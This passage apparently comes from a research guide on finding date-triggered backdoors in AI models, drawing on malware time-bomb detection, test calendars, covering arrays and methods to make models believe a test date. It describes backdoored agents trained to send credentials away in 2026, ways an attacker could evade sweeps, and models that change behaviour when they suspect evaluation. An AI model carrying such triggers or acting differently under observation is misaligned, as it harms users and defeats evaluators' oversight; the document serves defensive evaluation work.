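The software missed months and years because of the way Windows calculates them. Windows finds the month by subtracting the length of one month after another in a loop, much as the Zune did with years, so the result depends on how many times the loop runs. The software could follow direct arithmetic but not the number of repetitions. Kama Sutra and Sober.X were written in Visual Basic, which handles dates as text, and the software failed to follow that too. Sober.X also got the time from internet servers instead of the computer's clock, so the researchers had to imitate those servers.

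The results show that software can trace a date condition through a running program, but the researchers did not test it on unknown malware. Analysts had already published accounts of these worms, which the researchers used to confirm the software's findings. The researchers also did several steps by hand, including separating the worms' comparisons from those made by Windows. After examining the code manually, they concluded that better tracing would have found every condition.

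An unrealistic test network also misled the researchers at first. The Code Red worm seemed to check the date only once, because it stopped when its attempts to reach other computers got no answer. When the researchers made the network refuse the connections, the worm checked the date after every attempt. A simulated workplace for an AI agent can cause the same mistake if its tools don't respond as real ones would.

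Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues (2007), in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, automated more of the search. Their tool, MineSweeper, collects the conditions that lead to a piece of code and passes them to a solver, a program that calculates values that satisfy them all. MineSweeper then runs the malware with those values to see what it does. Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, note that MineSweeper found hidden behaviour in four real programs in under 30 minutes each, although a person still had to decide which behaviour was malicious.

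### Static detectors and their false alarms

An app store has to check far more programs than analysts can examine one by one. Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues (2016), in *TriggerScope*, therefore built a detector for Android apps that reads the code without running it. It looks for narrow conditions on the time, the phone's location or incoming text messages, in four stages:

- It follows every value that comes from one of these sources through the app.
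- It works out which conditions must hold for each block of code to run.
- It marks a condition as suspicious if it compares such a value with a constant written in the app.
- It raises an alarm if a suspicious condition controls a sensitive operation, such as sending data over the network.

Of 4,950 apps that used the time, 1,026 contained code that ran only under some time condition. The detector flagged 302 of these apps as suspicious. Of those, 30 performed a sensitive operation under the suspicious condition, and the final filters left 10.

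TriggerScope detected all 14 malicious apps, although a contractor had written 11 of them for the test. One of the three real ones compared the date with the text "05212011" and would send spam to everyone in the phone's contact list on 21 May 2011. The detector raised false alarms on 35 of 9,313 harmless apps, or 0.38%.

Samhi and Bartel later got much worse results. They could not obtain the original program, so they wrote their own version from the published description and ran it on 508,122 apps. It finished analysing about 80% of them and flagged 99,651. They estimated that it raised false alarms on at least 17% of apps. On a set of harmless apps chosen to resemble the original study's set, the rate was 27%.

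Time conditions made up 98% of the triggers flagged in the large test. Date conditions are easy to find in code, but they are often harmless. Ordinary apps constantly check the time, for example to end a free trial, count down to an event or stop trying to open the camera after a few seconds.

Samhi and Bartel could bring false alarms down to the original level by removing more than 90% of their list of sensitive operations, but the detector would then have missed between 70% and 95% of malicious apps. Differences between their version and the original may explain part of the gap, though TriggerScope's developers read the paper and raised no significant objection.

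*Difuzer* (2021) presents a competing detector and reports that 35 of TriggerScope's 37 alarms in one test (94.6%) were false. The original 0.38% is the share of harmless apps that set off an alarm. Both figures can be true of the same detector when real bombs are rare. If one app in 10,000 contains a bomb, a detector that flags 0.38% of harmless apps will raise about 38 false alarms for every real bomb. Difuzer did somewhat better than TriggerScope, with 72 of its 102 alarms false.

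These detectors still help show a reviewer where to look in the code. When Samhi and Bartel examined 200 apps by hand, the detector's output let them locate malicious code in less than two minutes on average. The reviewer can then read the condition and the code it controls, and decide whether it ends a free trial or triggers an attack.

### Conditions in code and conditions in weights

All these methods depend on how a conventional program handles time. It gets the time from a few identifiable places. Crandall and colleagues point out that, however a Windows program obtains and converts the local date, an analyst can trace it back to a single counter. The program then compares the time with another value, and the result determines what it does next. The comparison is in the code, and usually the value is too, so an analyst can find the condition and calculate the date without waiting for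 it.

A trained model has no such comparison. The software that runs the model turns the whole prompt, including any date, into numbers and puts them through much the same multiplications and additions whatever the date. An analyst who labelled the date and followed it through the calculation, as in Temporal Search, would find that almost every number calculated afterwards depended on it to some degree, with no single comparison to record or reverse.

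Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents to send credentials away when the year is 2026. In a NuGet package, this rule would be a line of code comparing the year with 2026. The agents follow the rule almost perfectly, but no line or individual number in their files states it, because it results from many weights acting together. An engineer who opened the file for another reason, as engineers did at Medco and Fannie Mae, would see nothing unusual. Researchers can look for statistical signs of a hidden condition inside a model, but that is a different task from reading a date comparison in code.

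### Obfuscated programs

This contrast may be too favourable to software, because malware writers often obfuscate their code (deliberately make it hard to read). Some obfuscated programs are very difficult to analyse, and Crandall and colleagues concede that an attacker who knew their method could evade it.

Analysts often find time bombs even in disguised code, because a program has to decode its instructions before a computer can run them. MyParty.A's code was compressed, so Crandall and colleagues let the worm unpack itself, stopped it when it requested the date, and read the unpacked code in memory. Antivirus researchers decoded Sober.X months before it was due to download new instructions in January 2006. They worked out the date and the web addresses it would use, and the companies hosting those addresses blocked them in advance.

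Encryption supports the objection better. *Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation* (Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues, 2008) showed that software can automatically encrypt the code behind a condition, using a key derived from the input that satisfies it. The program does not contain the key, so an analyst who reads it can't see the payload. Reversing the comparison does not help, because the code remains encrypted. In tests on existing malware, the method could hide much of the code that depended on a trigger.

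Encrypting a time bomb's code with a key derived from its trigger gives weak protection when the trigger is a date, because there are so few dates to try. A century has about 36,525 days, and a computer can test a key for each of them very quickly. Even if the key depended on the exact second, there would be only about 3.2 billion possibilities. The analyst can see that the program contains an encrypted block, and can recognise the right key because it produces working code. This kind of encryption also suits a single day better than a threshold condition, because the key has to come from one exact value and a threshold allows many.

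Someone trying dates on a model has no visible locked block to show that a payload exists, and cannot tell from a normal answer on one date whether the date was wrong or the payload did not fire that time.

Attackers can also leave a condition unencrypted and make it look like part of the app's normal work. *Beyond Conventional Triggers* (2026) describes logic bombs whose conditions closely match the way an app already uses the phone's sensors, and notes that most detectors look for conditions that stand out. An analyst can read such a condition but may not recognise it as malicious. This case is the most similar to detecting date-triggered behaviour in an AI model, although the analyst can still identify each condition in the app and test what it controls.

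An attacker can therefore make some programs almost as hard to read as a model. But hiding code takes deliberate work and often leaves signs. Fratantonio and colleagues argue that a cautious app store could treat obfuscation itself as grounds for suspicion or even rejection. An evaluator cannot apply that rule to models, because a harmless model's weights are just as unreadable as those of a model with a backdoor.

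## Choosing which dates and conditions to test

An evaluator can't find a date comparison in a trained model's weights, so they have to choose dates, put them in the model's input and watch what the model does. The dates on which testing takes place are a poor choice because an attacker might pick "a date that hasn't come yet" as the trigger (security company ProjectDiscovery, quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*).

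The basic method is a date sweep, which repeats the same tests with only the date changed. Before starting one, the evaluator needs a test calendar, which lists the dates to use and the reason for each.

### Building the test calendar

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 January 2027 and retire it at the end of 2029. The evaluator can build the calendar in six steps:

1. List every day of the intended service life. These three years contain 1,096 days, as do 2024 to 2026, because each period includes one leap year. Only a complete list is certain to include a condition that holds on one unremarkable day, such as 15 March 2027.
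2. Mark the boundary dates. These include 28 February and 1 March in every year, 29 February 2028, and the days around each new year. They mainly reveal accidental defects in the template, the harness and the tools, which do ordinary calendar arithmetic and can fail as Azure and the Zune did.
3. Mark public holidays and scheduled events, such as elections, major sporting events and the ends of financial quarters. These can reveal recurring conditions and short closed periods. Many holidays move, so the evaluator has to look them up for each year.
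4. Add dates between the end of the training data and the release. These can reveal a condition that depends on events the model did not meet in training.
5. Add dates that a faulty clock or an old default might supply. Examples are 1 January 1970, from which many computers count time, 1 January 2000, and 26 July 2024, the default in Llama 3.1's template. These dates show what the model does when the clock is wrong, and can reveal an accidental link to a date stamped on training examples.
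6. Add a few dates well after the planned retirement, such as one in 2032 and one in 2040. These can reveal a threshold condition that lies beyond the service life. They matter most for open-weight models, which people can go on using for as long as they like.

The fourth step follows from a 2024 study by Price, Panickssery and colleagues. They pointed out that an attacker wants a backdoor to stay inactive during training and evaluation, when most of the data describes past events. A simple trigger would therefore be the model's recognition that an event happened after its training data ends. The language models they studied could distinguish past events from future ones, and simple classifiers using the models' internal activity could do so with 90% accuracy. Such a trigger depends on the date implied by the events described, not the stated date. Dates between the end of training and the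 release are more practical to test because real news and emails from those months already exist, while the evaluator has to invent them for later dates.

Zahran and colleagues tested both clock-error dates on six open models. Accuracy changed by between −6.2 and +5.2 percentage points, about as much as with randomly chosen dates. A model that behaved very differently on 1 January 1970 would therefore be worth investigating.

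The complete list of days already contains most of the dates marked in the second and third steps. Marking them is still useful, because an evaluator who can't run every test on every day can run the longest and most realistic tests on the marked dates.

The test calendar also needs comparison dates, which help to identify the condition after a model misbehaves. If a model misbehaves on 28 March 2027, the condition could be that exact day or 28 March in any year. It could also be Easter Sunday, or the last Sunday in March, when clocks change in Europe. In 2028 the three recurring conditions fall on 28 March, 16 April and 26 March respectively, so testing those dates can distinguish them. If the model behaves normally on all three, the condition is probably specific to 2027.

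Testers should vary the month and the year separately when choosing comparison dates, because ordinary models can be more sensitive to one than the other. Zahran and colleagues found that January dates changed the output of Llama 3.2 3B five times as much as its median date did. For the Mistral and gpt-oss models they tested, the year mattered most. If a model behaves oddly in January 2028, testers should compare that behaviour with its behaviour in other Januaries and in other months of 2028.

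### How many dates each condition needs

The number of dates to test depends on the kind of condition. The table is based on the assumption that the evaluator can always tell from a test whether the payload fired, but in practice each test has to include several prompts.

| Kind of condition | Dates certain to reveal it | Number of dates |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold between 2027 and 2029 | 31 December 2029 | 1 |
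| Day of the week | Any seven days in a row | 7 |
| Day of the month | Every day of a month with 31 days | 31 |
| Annual date or holiday | Every day of 2028 | 366 |
| Closed period of at least two weeks | Every 14th day | 78 |
| Single day | Every day | 1,096 |

The 78 dates in the fifth row all fall on the same day of the week. If that day is Tuesday, the sweep cannot find a behaviour that appears only at weekends. Testing every 13th day uses 84 dates and covers all seven days of the week.

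Testing one date in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029 would show whether the agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained exhibit the behaviour only in 2026 or continue it afterwards.

After the payload has appeared on the last day of the calendar, the evaluator can find a threshold by repeatedly halving the range of possible days. At first the threshold could be any of the 1,096 days, so the evaluator tests the middle one, 1 July 2028. If the payload appears, the threshold is on or before that day; otherwise it is later. Either way, 548 possible days remain.

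Suppose the threshold is 1 January 2028. The payload appears in the first test, on 1 July 2028. The second test, on 1 October 2027, is normal, and the third, on 15 February 2028, shows the payload again. These three tests have reduced 1,096 possible days to 137. Ten tests can distinguish only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, but 11 can distinguish 2,048, so 11 are always enough. One wrong result would send the search into the wrong half, so it is worth repeating the tests on the days just before and after the threshold it finds.

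Halving the date range works because testing one day also gives information about other days. A normal result on 1 July 2028 rules out every earlier threshold. It rules out far fewer closed periods, since a period might have ended in June or might begin in August. For a single-day condition, it rules out only the day tested and leaves 1,095 others, with no reason to search the earlier days before the later ones.

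Once a sweep hits a closed period, halving becomes useful again. Suppose a sweep tests every 13th day, and the payload appears on one tested date but not on the tested dates before and after it. The period could have started on any of 13 days and ended on any of 13, so four tests are enough to find the start and four more to find the end, provided the period has no gaps.

Testing random days is a poor way to find a single-day condition. Fifty random days out of 1,096 have a 4.6% chance of including it. To reach 95%, the evaluator would have to test 1,042 days. The same 50 days have about a 48% chance of including part of a two-week period, whereas the 78 regularly spaced dates are certain to do so.

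Testing each of the 1,096 days from 2024 to 2026 with 20 prompts takes 21,920 runs, which is practical for short questions. Zahran and colleagues screened all of these days on their six models by measuring how far each date changed the text the model was likely to produce. They then scored the models' answers on only a small selection of dates, including the six that changed the output most. Agents take longer to test. If each task took an hour, 21,920 runs would need two and a half years of running time, although many could run at once. An evaluator could use short tasks to test every day and keep long tasks for dates marked for closer testing.

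This approach can't cover every date a template could produce. Zahran and colleagues counted about 3.7 million combinations of day, month and four-digit year, including impossible ones such as 31 February. Testing them all with 20 prompts each would take more than 74 million runs.

### A trigger that lasts one day

In August 2026, an author using the name "chkn little" published a demonstration of a single-day trigger on the website Morgin.ai. It used a modified version of Qwen 3.5 2B, a small open-weight model, running in OpenCode, a harness for programming agents. According to PC Format's *Model AI może mieć ukryty „wyłącznik czasowy”* (2026), OpenCode automatically writes the computer's date into the model's instructions, along with details such as the working folder and the operating system. When the stated date was 1 September 2026, the model ignored the user's question and issued a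 command to create a harmless text file with the date in its name.

The author tested the trigger date with ten prompts that were not in the training data, and the model issued the command for nine of them. It never did so on adjacent days or on 1 September in other years.

A single date, such as 1 September 2026, is the hardest kind of calendar condition to find because the model behaves normally on neighbouring dates. An evaluator who tested 31 August and 2 September 2026 would get two normal results, as would one who tested the first day of every month in 2025 and 2027.

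A complete sweep would easily find a payload triggered on a single date if the evaluator looked at each date separately. With 20 prompts per date and a 90% response rate, the payload would appear in about 18 of the 21,920 runs, all on the same date. An evaluator who looked only at the overall rate of 0.08% could mistake those runs for random errors.

Nine out of ten comes from a small sample, so the true rate could be as low as about 56%. Even at that rate, the chance that five prompts on the right day would all miss the payload is less than 2%. The payload was also unusually easy to recognise, because it replaced the answer instead of accompanying it.

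A sweep can produce the same pattern when a model has no date trigger. The trading firm Jane Street published several models with hidden triggers in a public contest to find them. Kruger (2026) reported in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* that one of them had a date trigger. When the system prompt gave the date as October 2025, the model agreed to write "I hate you" 100 times, which it otherwise refused to do. Kruger did not get this result with six other months of 2025, or with October of 2024, 2027 or 2030.

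In May, Jane Street announced the winners and revealed that the real trigger was a grid of dots and letter Os, a starting position in the mathematical simulation Game of Life. Kruger withdrew the claim and concluded that the model had been playing along with the prompt. The original write-up gives one response length with the date and one without it, but no rates over repeated trials, so it doesn't show how often the model complied in either condition, and good comparison dates could not make up for the missing rates.

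### Combining dates with other conditions

Matsuoka lists other conditions that a trigger may combine with a date, including the language, the place, the tools an agent has permission to use, and information that builds up over several turns of a conversation.

Software testers use covering arrays to partly solve the problem of having too many combinations to test. These arrays help find faults that depend on more than one setting. In an example from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a fault appears only when a program's altitude setting is 0 and its volume setting is below 2.2. A covering array is a table with one test in each row and one factor, such as altitude, in each column. In an array of strength 2, every pair of values from any two columns appears together in at least one row. Strength 3 does the same for every triple of values from any three columns.

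Covering every pair of values takes far fewer tests than covering every complete combination, because each test covers many pairs at once. With 20 factors, one test covers 190 pairs. If each factor has five possible values, there are 4,750 pairs to cover, compared with 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, complete combinations. *Combinatorial Testing*, a reference chapter published by IGI Global, reports that as few as 45 tests can cover all the pairs.

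The following array varies four factors in tests of an AI agent: the date, the user's location, the language of the request and the agent's tool access. Each factor has three values, which makes 81 combinations, but nine tests cover every pair of values from different factors.

| Test | Date | Location | Language | Tool access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 June 2027 | United States | English | None |
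| 2 | 10 June 2027 | France | French | Read files |
| 3 | 10 June 2027 | India | Hindi | Run commands |
| 4 | 29 February 2028 | United States | French | Run commands |
| 5 | 29 February 2028 | France | Hindi | None |
| 6 | 29 February 2028 | India | English | Read files |
| 7 | 7 November 2028 | United States | Hindi | Read files |
| 8 | 7 November 2028 | France | English | Run commands |
| 9 | 7 November 2028 | India | French | None |

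Suppose a backdoor becomes active on 7 November 2028, the day of the US presidential election, but only if the agent can run commands. Test 8 satisfies both conditions. If the user must also be in the United States, none of the nine tests will set it off, because the only test with that date and location lets the agent read files but not run commands. An array of strength 3 would include this combination of three conditions, but it needs 27 tests.

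Tool access can affect the payload as well as the trigger. Test 5 is the only one that combines 29 February with France, and it gives the agent no tools. If that pair triggered a harmful command, the agent could not run it, so the evaluator would see a normal result and could wrongly rule out the pair. The evaluator can avoid this by repeating such tests with the tools switched on.

Three dates are also far too few. With all 1,096 days in the first column and three values in each of the others, the array grows quickly:

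| Coverage | Tests | Runs with 20 prompts per test |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 3,288 | 65,760 |
| Every triple | 9,864 | 197,280 |
| Every combination | 29,592 | 591,840 |

A covering array has to pair every day with each value of the next factor, so it needs at least as many tests as the number of days multiplied by the number of those values. Covering arrays therefore save fewer tests when one factor is a date than when all the factors have only a few values. If the evaluator is looking only for date thresholds, one late date can replace the full list of days, which leaves 27 combinations of the other three factors.

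### How many factors a trigger may need

Testers of conventional software can often test only combinations of a few values. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports data on a web server in which a single value, such as a file name that was too long, caused about 40% of failures. Pairs caused another 30%, and three or fewer values accounted for almost 90%. Testing every pair would therefore have missed about 30% of failures. Studies of other kinds of software found a similar pattern, and NIST (2016) reported that no known failure had involved more than six factors, so NIST's *Combinatorial testing* describes tests of all five-way or six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive".

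That evidence comes from accidental faults in conventional programs, and it is not a reliable guide to AI models. Nobody has shown that conditions arising by accident in trained networks involve equally few factors. An attacker also chooses how many factors to require, and one who knew that evaluators tested every combination of six could require a seventh.

Each condition an attacker adds to a trigger makes the payload fire on fewer occasions. A backdoor meant to affect as many users as possible would therefore work best with a simple trigger. But an attacker with a particular target may already know its location, language and tools, and can add these to the trigger without making the payload any less likely to fire on that target.

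An attacker can also evade a covering array with a backdoor that depends on only two factors, if one of them must take a value that the evaluator left out. For example, the array above would miss a backdoor that required 8 November 2028 and a user in France, because that date isn't in the first column. Increasing the array's strength wouldn't help. The array would also miss a backdoor that required a city, customer name or tool that the evaluator did not think to include.

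An organisation testing a model for its own use has an easier task than a developer releasing one to the public. If it will run an agent in one country and one language with a fixed set of tools, it can hold those settings constant and test all 1,096 days. The sweep then takes 21,920 runs and covers any trigger that combines a date with those settings, however many of the settings the trigger requires.

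## Making the model take the test date as real

For each date on the test calendar, the evaluator has to state the date where the model normally reads it, make the rest of the input consistent with it, and check whether the model takes it as real. Even then, a model can state the test date correctly but write as if it were an earlier year, or treat an unlikely date as a sign that it is being tested.

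### Setting the stated date

When the model runs on the evaluator's own computers, the evaluator can set the date in five steps:

1. Fix the date in the chat template, or in the system prompt if the template has no place for one. Otherwise the model may receive the computer's date, an old default or no date at all. The wording and date format should match normal use, because a backdoor that responds to "1 September 2026" may not respond to "2026-09-01".
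2. Check the final text that the template produces from all the messages. It should contain the test date, and nothing in it should give a different current date.
3. Make every other source agree, including the clock, files and websites that an agent can see.
4. Let time pass during the test. An agent that has worked for an hour should not find the clock unchanged.
5. Save the final text and the tool results from every run, as a record of the date the model received.

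For ordinary benchmarks, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues advise removing the date from the template where possible, and otherwise using one fixed date and reporting it. A date sweep needs the date in the template because the date is the condition under test.

If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider may add its own date, and the evaluator can't see the final text the model receives. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer's forum post from February 2026, describes the resulting conflict. The developer was testing a scheduling agent that used search results from one particular day. The developer's system prompt began "Behave as though today's date is 2026-02-06." When asked for the date, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models gave 6 February. GPT-5 mini gave 12 February, with the explanation that this date was in the system message, which it followed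 over the developer's instruction.

The developer reported only one answer per model. We also don't know whether GPT-5.2 received a conflicting date, so its correct answer may not mean that it handles such conflicts better. The instruction had another weakness, since "behave as though" implies that the date is not real. It is better to state the date plainly, in the form the template normally uses. If the provider's own date can't be replaced, the evaluator needs access to a version of the service that doesn't add one.

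### Making the other sources agree

An agent can find the date in many places besides the prompt. Suppose the test date is in 2029 and the evaluator is working in 2026:

| Source | What goes wrong | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Clock and command output | Commands return the real date | Run the tools on an isolated virtual machine with its clock set to 2029 |
| File times | Files date from the day the tester made them | Set the clock before creating the files, because some file times are hard to edit afterwards |
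| Version histories | The latest change to a program was in 2026 | Rewrite both of the dates that Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, stores with each change |
| Certificates | Real websites' security certificates have expired | Issue test certificates that are valid in 2029 |
| Search results | Live pages describe 2026 | Use a saved or invented collection of pages, or switch search off |
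| Emails, calendars and memory files | The newest entries are three years old | Move the entries forward or write new ones |

Moving the clock forward requires the same precautions as in ordinary software tests. Moving the records forward is harder because they refer to one another. Adding a whole number of weeks to every date preserves the intervals and the days of the week, but not the holidays. For example, adding 104 weeks moves an email sent on Christmas Day 2026 to 22 December 2028. Dates mentioned in the messages have to change too.

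Small mismatches can have large effects. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page and asked what was true on a particular day. One question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The older version named the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer one, from 8 July 2025, named the Boston Bruins. Each version carried the date of its last revision and a supposed collection date.

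The researchers gave one version the collection date 16 July and the other 17 July, then swapped only the dates. The swap should not have mattered, because collecting an old page does not update it. But across 595 pages, five open models' accuracy was 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points lower when the older version's collection date matched the date in the question. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 28.3%.

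Models told not to choose by collection date still lost 37.9 to 50.8 points in a test on 128 other pages. Swapping dates far from the one in the question had much smaller effects. The original swap also had much smaller effects on two leading commercial models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. An evaluator should therefore measure this sensitivity in the model under test. In a sensitive model, one file with the wrong date could change the result on a single test date and look like a hidden trigger.

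### The year a model gives and the year its verbs imply

Even when every source agrees, the model may accept the test date only in part. van Adrichem and colleagues showed this in August 2026 with their two measures of a model's current year. The direct measure is the average answer to ten questions such as "As of today, what is the year?" The verb measure uses the opening "In [year] there" and compares the probabilities of the next word. The implied year is the earliest one for which

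P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will).

If a model is more likely to continue "In 2022 there" with "was" but "In 2023 there" with "will", its implied year is 2023. In 13 models without assistant training, the implied year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. Other wordings of the opening gave consistent results.

The team fine-tuned OLMo2-1B, a small open model, to expect the year in the system prompt. When they stated a year there, the model's direct answers matched it in 94.6% of cases, but its verbs matched it in only 1.7%. These figures cover all 351 years from 1900 to 2250.

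| Year in the system prompt | Year given when asked | Year implied by verbs |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2022 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2024 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2030 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2023 |

The implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030, whatever year the prompt stated. The 1.7% match rate across 351 target years amounts to six matches, all within those 12 years. The overall rate therefore overstates the problem for an evaluator testing only a few years ahead, although half the target years in that range still failed.

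Other models gave mixed results. With a year in the system prompt, Qwen3.5-9B always gave the right year when asked, but its verbs matched that year in only 1.1% of cases. The larger Qwen3.5-27B also always answered correctly, and its verbs matched in 53.3% of cases, the highest match rate of any model. Gemma 3 4B gave the right year only 23.1% of the time, but its verbs matched in 39.9% of cases. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a new model will follow the year in the system prompt on either measure.

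Changing the weights also failed to move the stated and implied years together. The team fine-tuned eight copies of OLMo2-1B on data with every year shifted by a fixed amount. The answers to direct questions moved with the data, but the implied year matched the target in only one copy. Editing the weights that link years to verbs brought the implied year within six years of the target in all eight tests, but the model still gave 2022 or 2023 when asked directly. The team also found that the two measures depend on different processes inside the model.

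A sweep that changes only the system prompt tests for behaviours that depend on the stated date, but may miss those that depend on the date implied by the rest of the conversation. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained responded to the stated year, so changing it was enough to trigger their payload. A backdoor that responds to signs of events after the end of training, as Price and colleagues proposed, might stay inactive if the system prompt states 2029 but everything else in the conversation resembles 2024.

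The verb measure is only indirect evidence about such a backdoor. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar pattern by counting which verbs accompany each year in the training text, so the measure may reflect wording habits more than any general estimate of the present. Nobody has shown that a hidden condition would depend on the same process.

Test dates in the past have a different problem, because the model already knows what happened next. In *Fake Date Tests*, a working paper from the Bank of Russia, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) asked models for economic forecasts and told them to use no knowledge from after a cutoff date, apart from the statistics in the prompt. They then moved the stated date of the forecast far beyond the models' release, leaving the cutoff and the statistics unchanged. A model that followed the instruction should have made the same forecasts, but none of the models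 did. A normal result in a test dated 2020 therefore doesn't show how the model would have behaved without its knowledge of later years.

### Testing conditions on the implied date

To test a condition that depends on the date implied by a conversation's content, the evaluator has to change that content as well as the stated date. For dates after the model's release, the evaluator has to invent the content.

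A simulated office needs a consistent history. If an agent opens a calendar on 6 March 2029, it should find the meetings arranged by then and none of the changes made on 7 March. *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (2026) describes a simulated workplace that can show an agent the records as they stood at any chosen moment. The simulation was not designed for date sweeps, but an evaluator could use the same approach to keep the records in an invented 2029 consistent.

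Replaying real work is more convincing. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reviews two such methods. One replays a real agent's session and adds the test at the end. The other removes identifying details from the beginnings of real conversations and has the new model continue them. With the second method, models suspected an evaluation about as often as they did in real use. But these sessions and conversations, like GPSD's test recordings, all come from the past, so they can't show what a conversation in 2029 will contain.

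The evaluator also needs evidence that the invented material is convincing. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used three checks on a simulated programming assistant:

- They gave a model two transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation.
- After a session, they asked the model whether it had just been in an evaluation.
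- They searched the model's reasoning and answers for unprompted remarks about being tested.

On ordinary programming tasks, most models did worse than chance at identifying the simulated transcript, and the best was right 62% of the time. When the simulated tasks gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research, every model distinguished them from real use more than half the time. A realistic setting is therefore not enough to make an unusual task pass for real use, and a date sweep should use ordinary tasks wherever they would reveal the payload.

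Invented material for 2029 can't be compared with real transcripts from that year, because none exist yet. An evaluator could instead use the same method to invent material for a recent month and compare it with real records from that month. If the model can't tell them apart, the method is probably good enough for ordinary office details. The result is weaker evidence about 2029, when the real records will refer to events that nobody can predict. Leaving out public events makes mistakes less likely, but it also removes clues to the date that a hidden condition might depend on.

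### When the date itself suggests a test

Some models doubt even a true date if it falls after their training. Users had noticed this in Google's Gemini 3 by November 2025. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quotes the model's reasoning on 12 February 2026, when it had the correct date and real search results about recent US politics. The model concluded the results were "almost certainly simulated" and treated the stated date as further evidence of a test. It still reached a reasonable answer nearly every time, so an evaluator who read only the answers would have missed the doubt.

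Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* measured this "date confusion" with 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026, counting how often the model expressed doubt, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year was really 2026. The paper traced most of the effect to the example answers used in fine-tuning. Gemini 3 Flash still expressed doubt after training on answers written by another Gemini model, but not after training on answers from other companies' models. Replacing the Gemini answers to the roughly 7% of prompts whose answer mentioned a date removed the doubt, whereas deleting those prompts had almost no effect. The reaction varies with a model's training, so an evaluator has to measure it in each new model.

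The format of a date can also reveal a simulation. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents looked after a simulated crew. In early trials the sensor timestamps counted up from zero, and agents cited this as a sign that they were in a simulation. The researchers switched to realistic calendar dates, made each tool call advance the time slightly, and replaced artificial sensor names. In the 672 sessions they then analysed, no agent described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reports. The researchers made these changes at the same time, so we can't tell how much the dates contributed. The agents may also have had suspicions they did not write down.

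Capable agents also investigate whether their environment is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes simulated hacking exercises in which most models considered whether the websites they reached were simulated. In one run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 examined a certificate and wrongly concluded that it had reached the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. An expired certificate, or one from an unfamiliar issuer, could reveal to such a model that the test date is false.

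These suspicions matter to a date sweep because they can change behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that four models refused harmful requests 9.0 percentage points more often on average when a tag marked the conversation as an evaluation. Telling the models openly that the conversation was a scored safety test raised refusals by 13.8 points. If a model accepts dates in 2026 but takes dates from 2028 onwards as signs of a safety test, its refusals could rise at the start of 2028, and the rise could look like a threshold condition. The same caution could also hide harmful behaviour that would appear when the date really is 2028.

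Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In a separate research update, Google DeepMind found that Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when it believed a scenario was a safety test or a trap, but more often when it believed the scenario was a puzzle or a game without real consequences. The researchers did not show that these beliefs caused the difference. If the beliefs did cause it, a date the model doubts could produce either a false alarm or a false clean result, depending on what the model thinks the test is for. Neither study varied the date, so how large this effect would be in a date sweep is unknown.

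An evaluator can estimate how much the model doubts the test date by running the same simulated tasks under today's date and under each test date, then counting its remarks about tests, fiction or false dates. If doubt rises sharply on the dates where behaviour changes, the evaluator should make the simulated material more convincing and repeat the test before concluding that the model has a date trigger. A low count is less informative, because a model can act on a suspicion without mentioning it.

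### Checking that the test date took effect

The final text shows which date the model received. Several further checks show whether the model used it:

- **Ask for the date in a separate session.** The session should have the same system prompt and tools as the test. Asking during the test could draw attention to the date. Several wordings are better than one, and the questions should cover the day and month as well as the year.
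- **Set a task that depends on the date.** For example, ask which unpaid bills are overdue. A wrong answer does not prove that the date failed to arrive, because an agent can notice the date and still ignore it, as Su and colleagues found. The evaluator has to read the reasoning too.
- **Search the agent's records for other dates.** A single command that returns the real date can undo the rest of the preparation.
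- **Measure the implied year.** With an open model, the evaluator can repeat the verb test with the system prompt and documents in place. Questions about recent events are a poor substitute. When van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo2 models with assistant training for the latest winners and office-holders, the models refused to answer 54% of the time, and only 25% of their replies were up to date.

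An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can also test the whole setup by training in a known trigger. They could train one copy to add a harmless code word to its answers when the stated date is in 2028 or later. If the word doesn't appear in the simulated 2028, either the date is not reaching the model or something else in the input is overriding it. They could train another copy to add the word when it is given real news from after its original training data, with no date stated. If that copy also adds the word when given the invented documents for 2029, the documents probably resemble real later events closely enough to set off a trigger of that kind.

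## Telling a hidden trigger from the ordinary effect of changing the date

A date sweep gives different results on different dates even for a model with no hidden trigger. Two studies published in autumn 2026 measured the size of these ordinary differences. An evaluator needs that baseline to decide which differences are worth investigating.

### How much ordinary models change with the date

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine open models the same questions under every date in 2024, changing only the date in the system prompt. They used one of the nine models to check that no answer depended on the current date. Repeated runs under the same date gave identical output, so the differences in output between dates came from the date alone.

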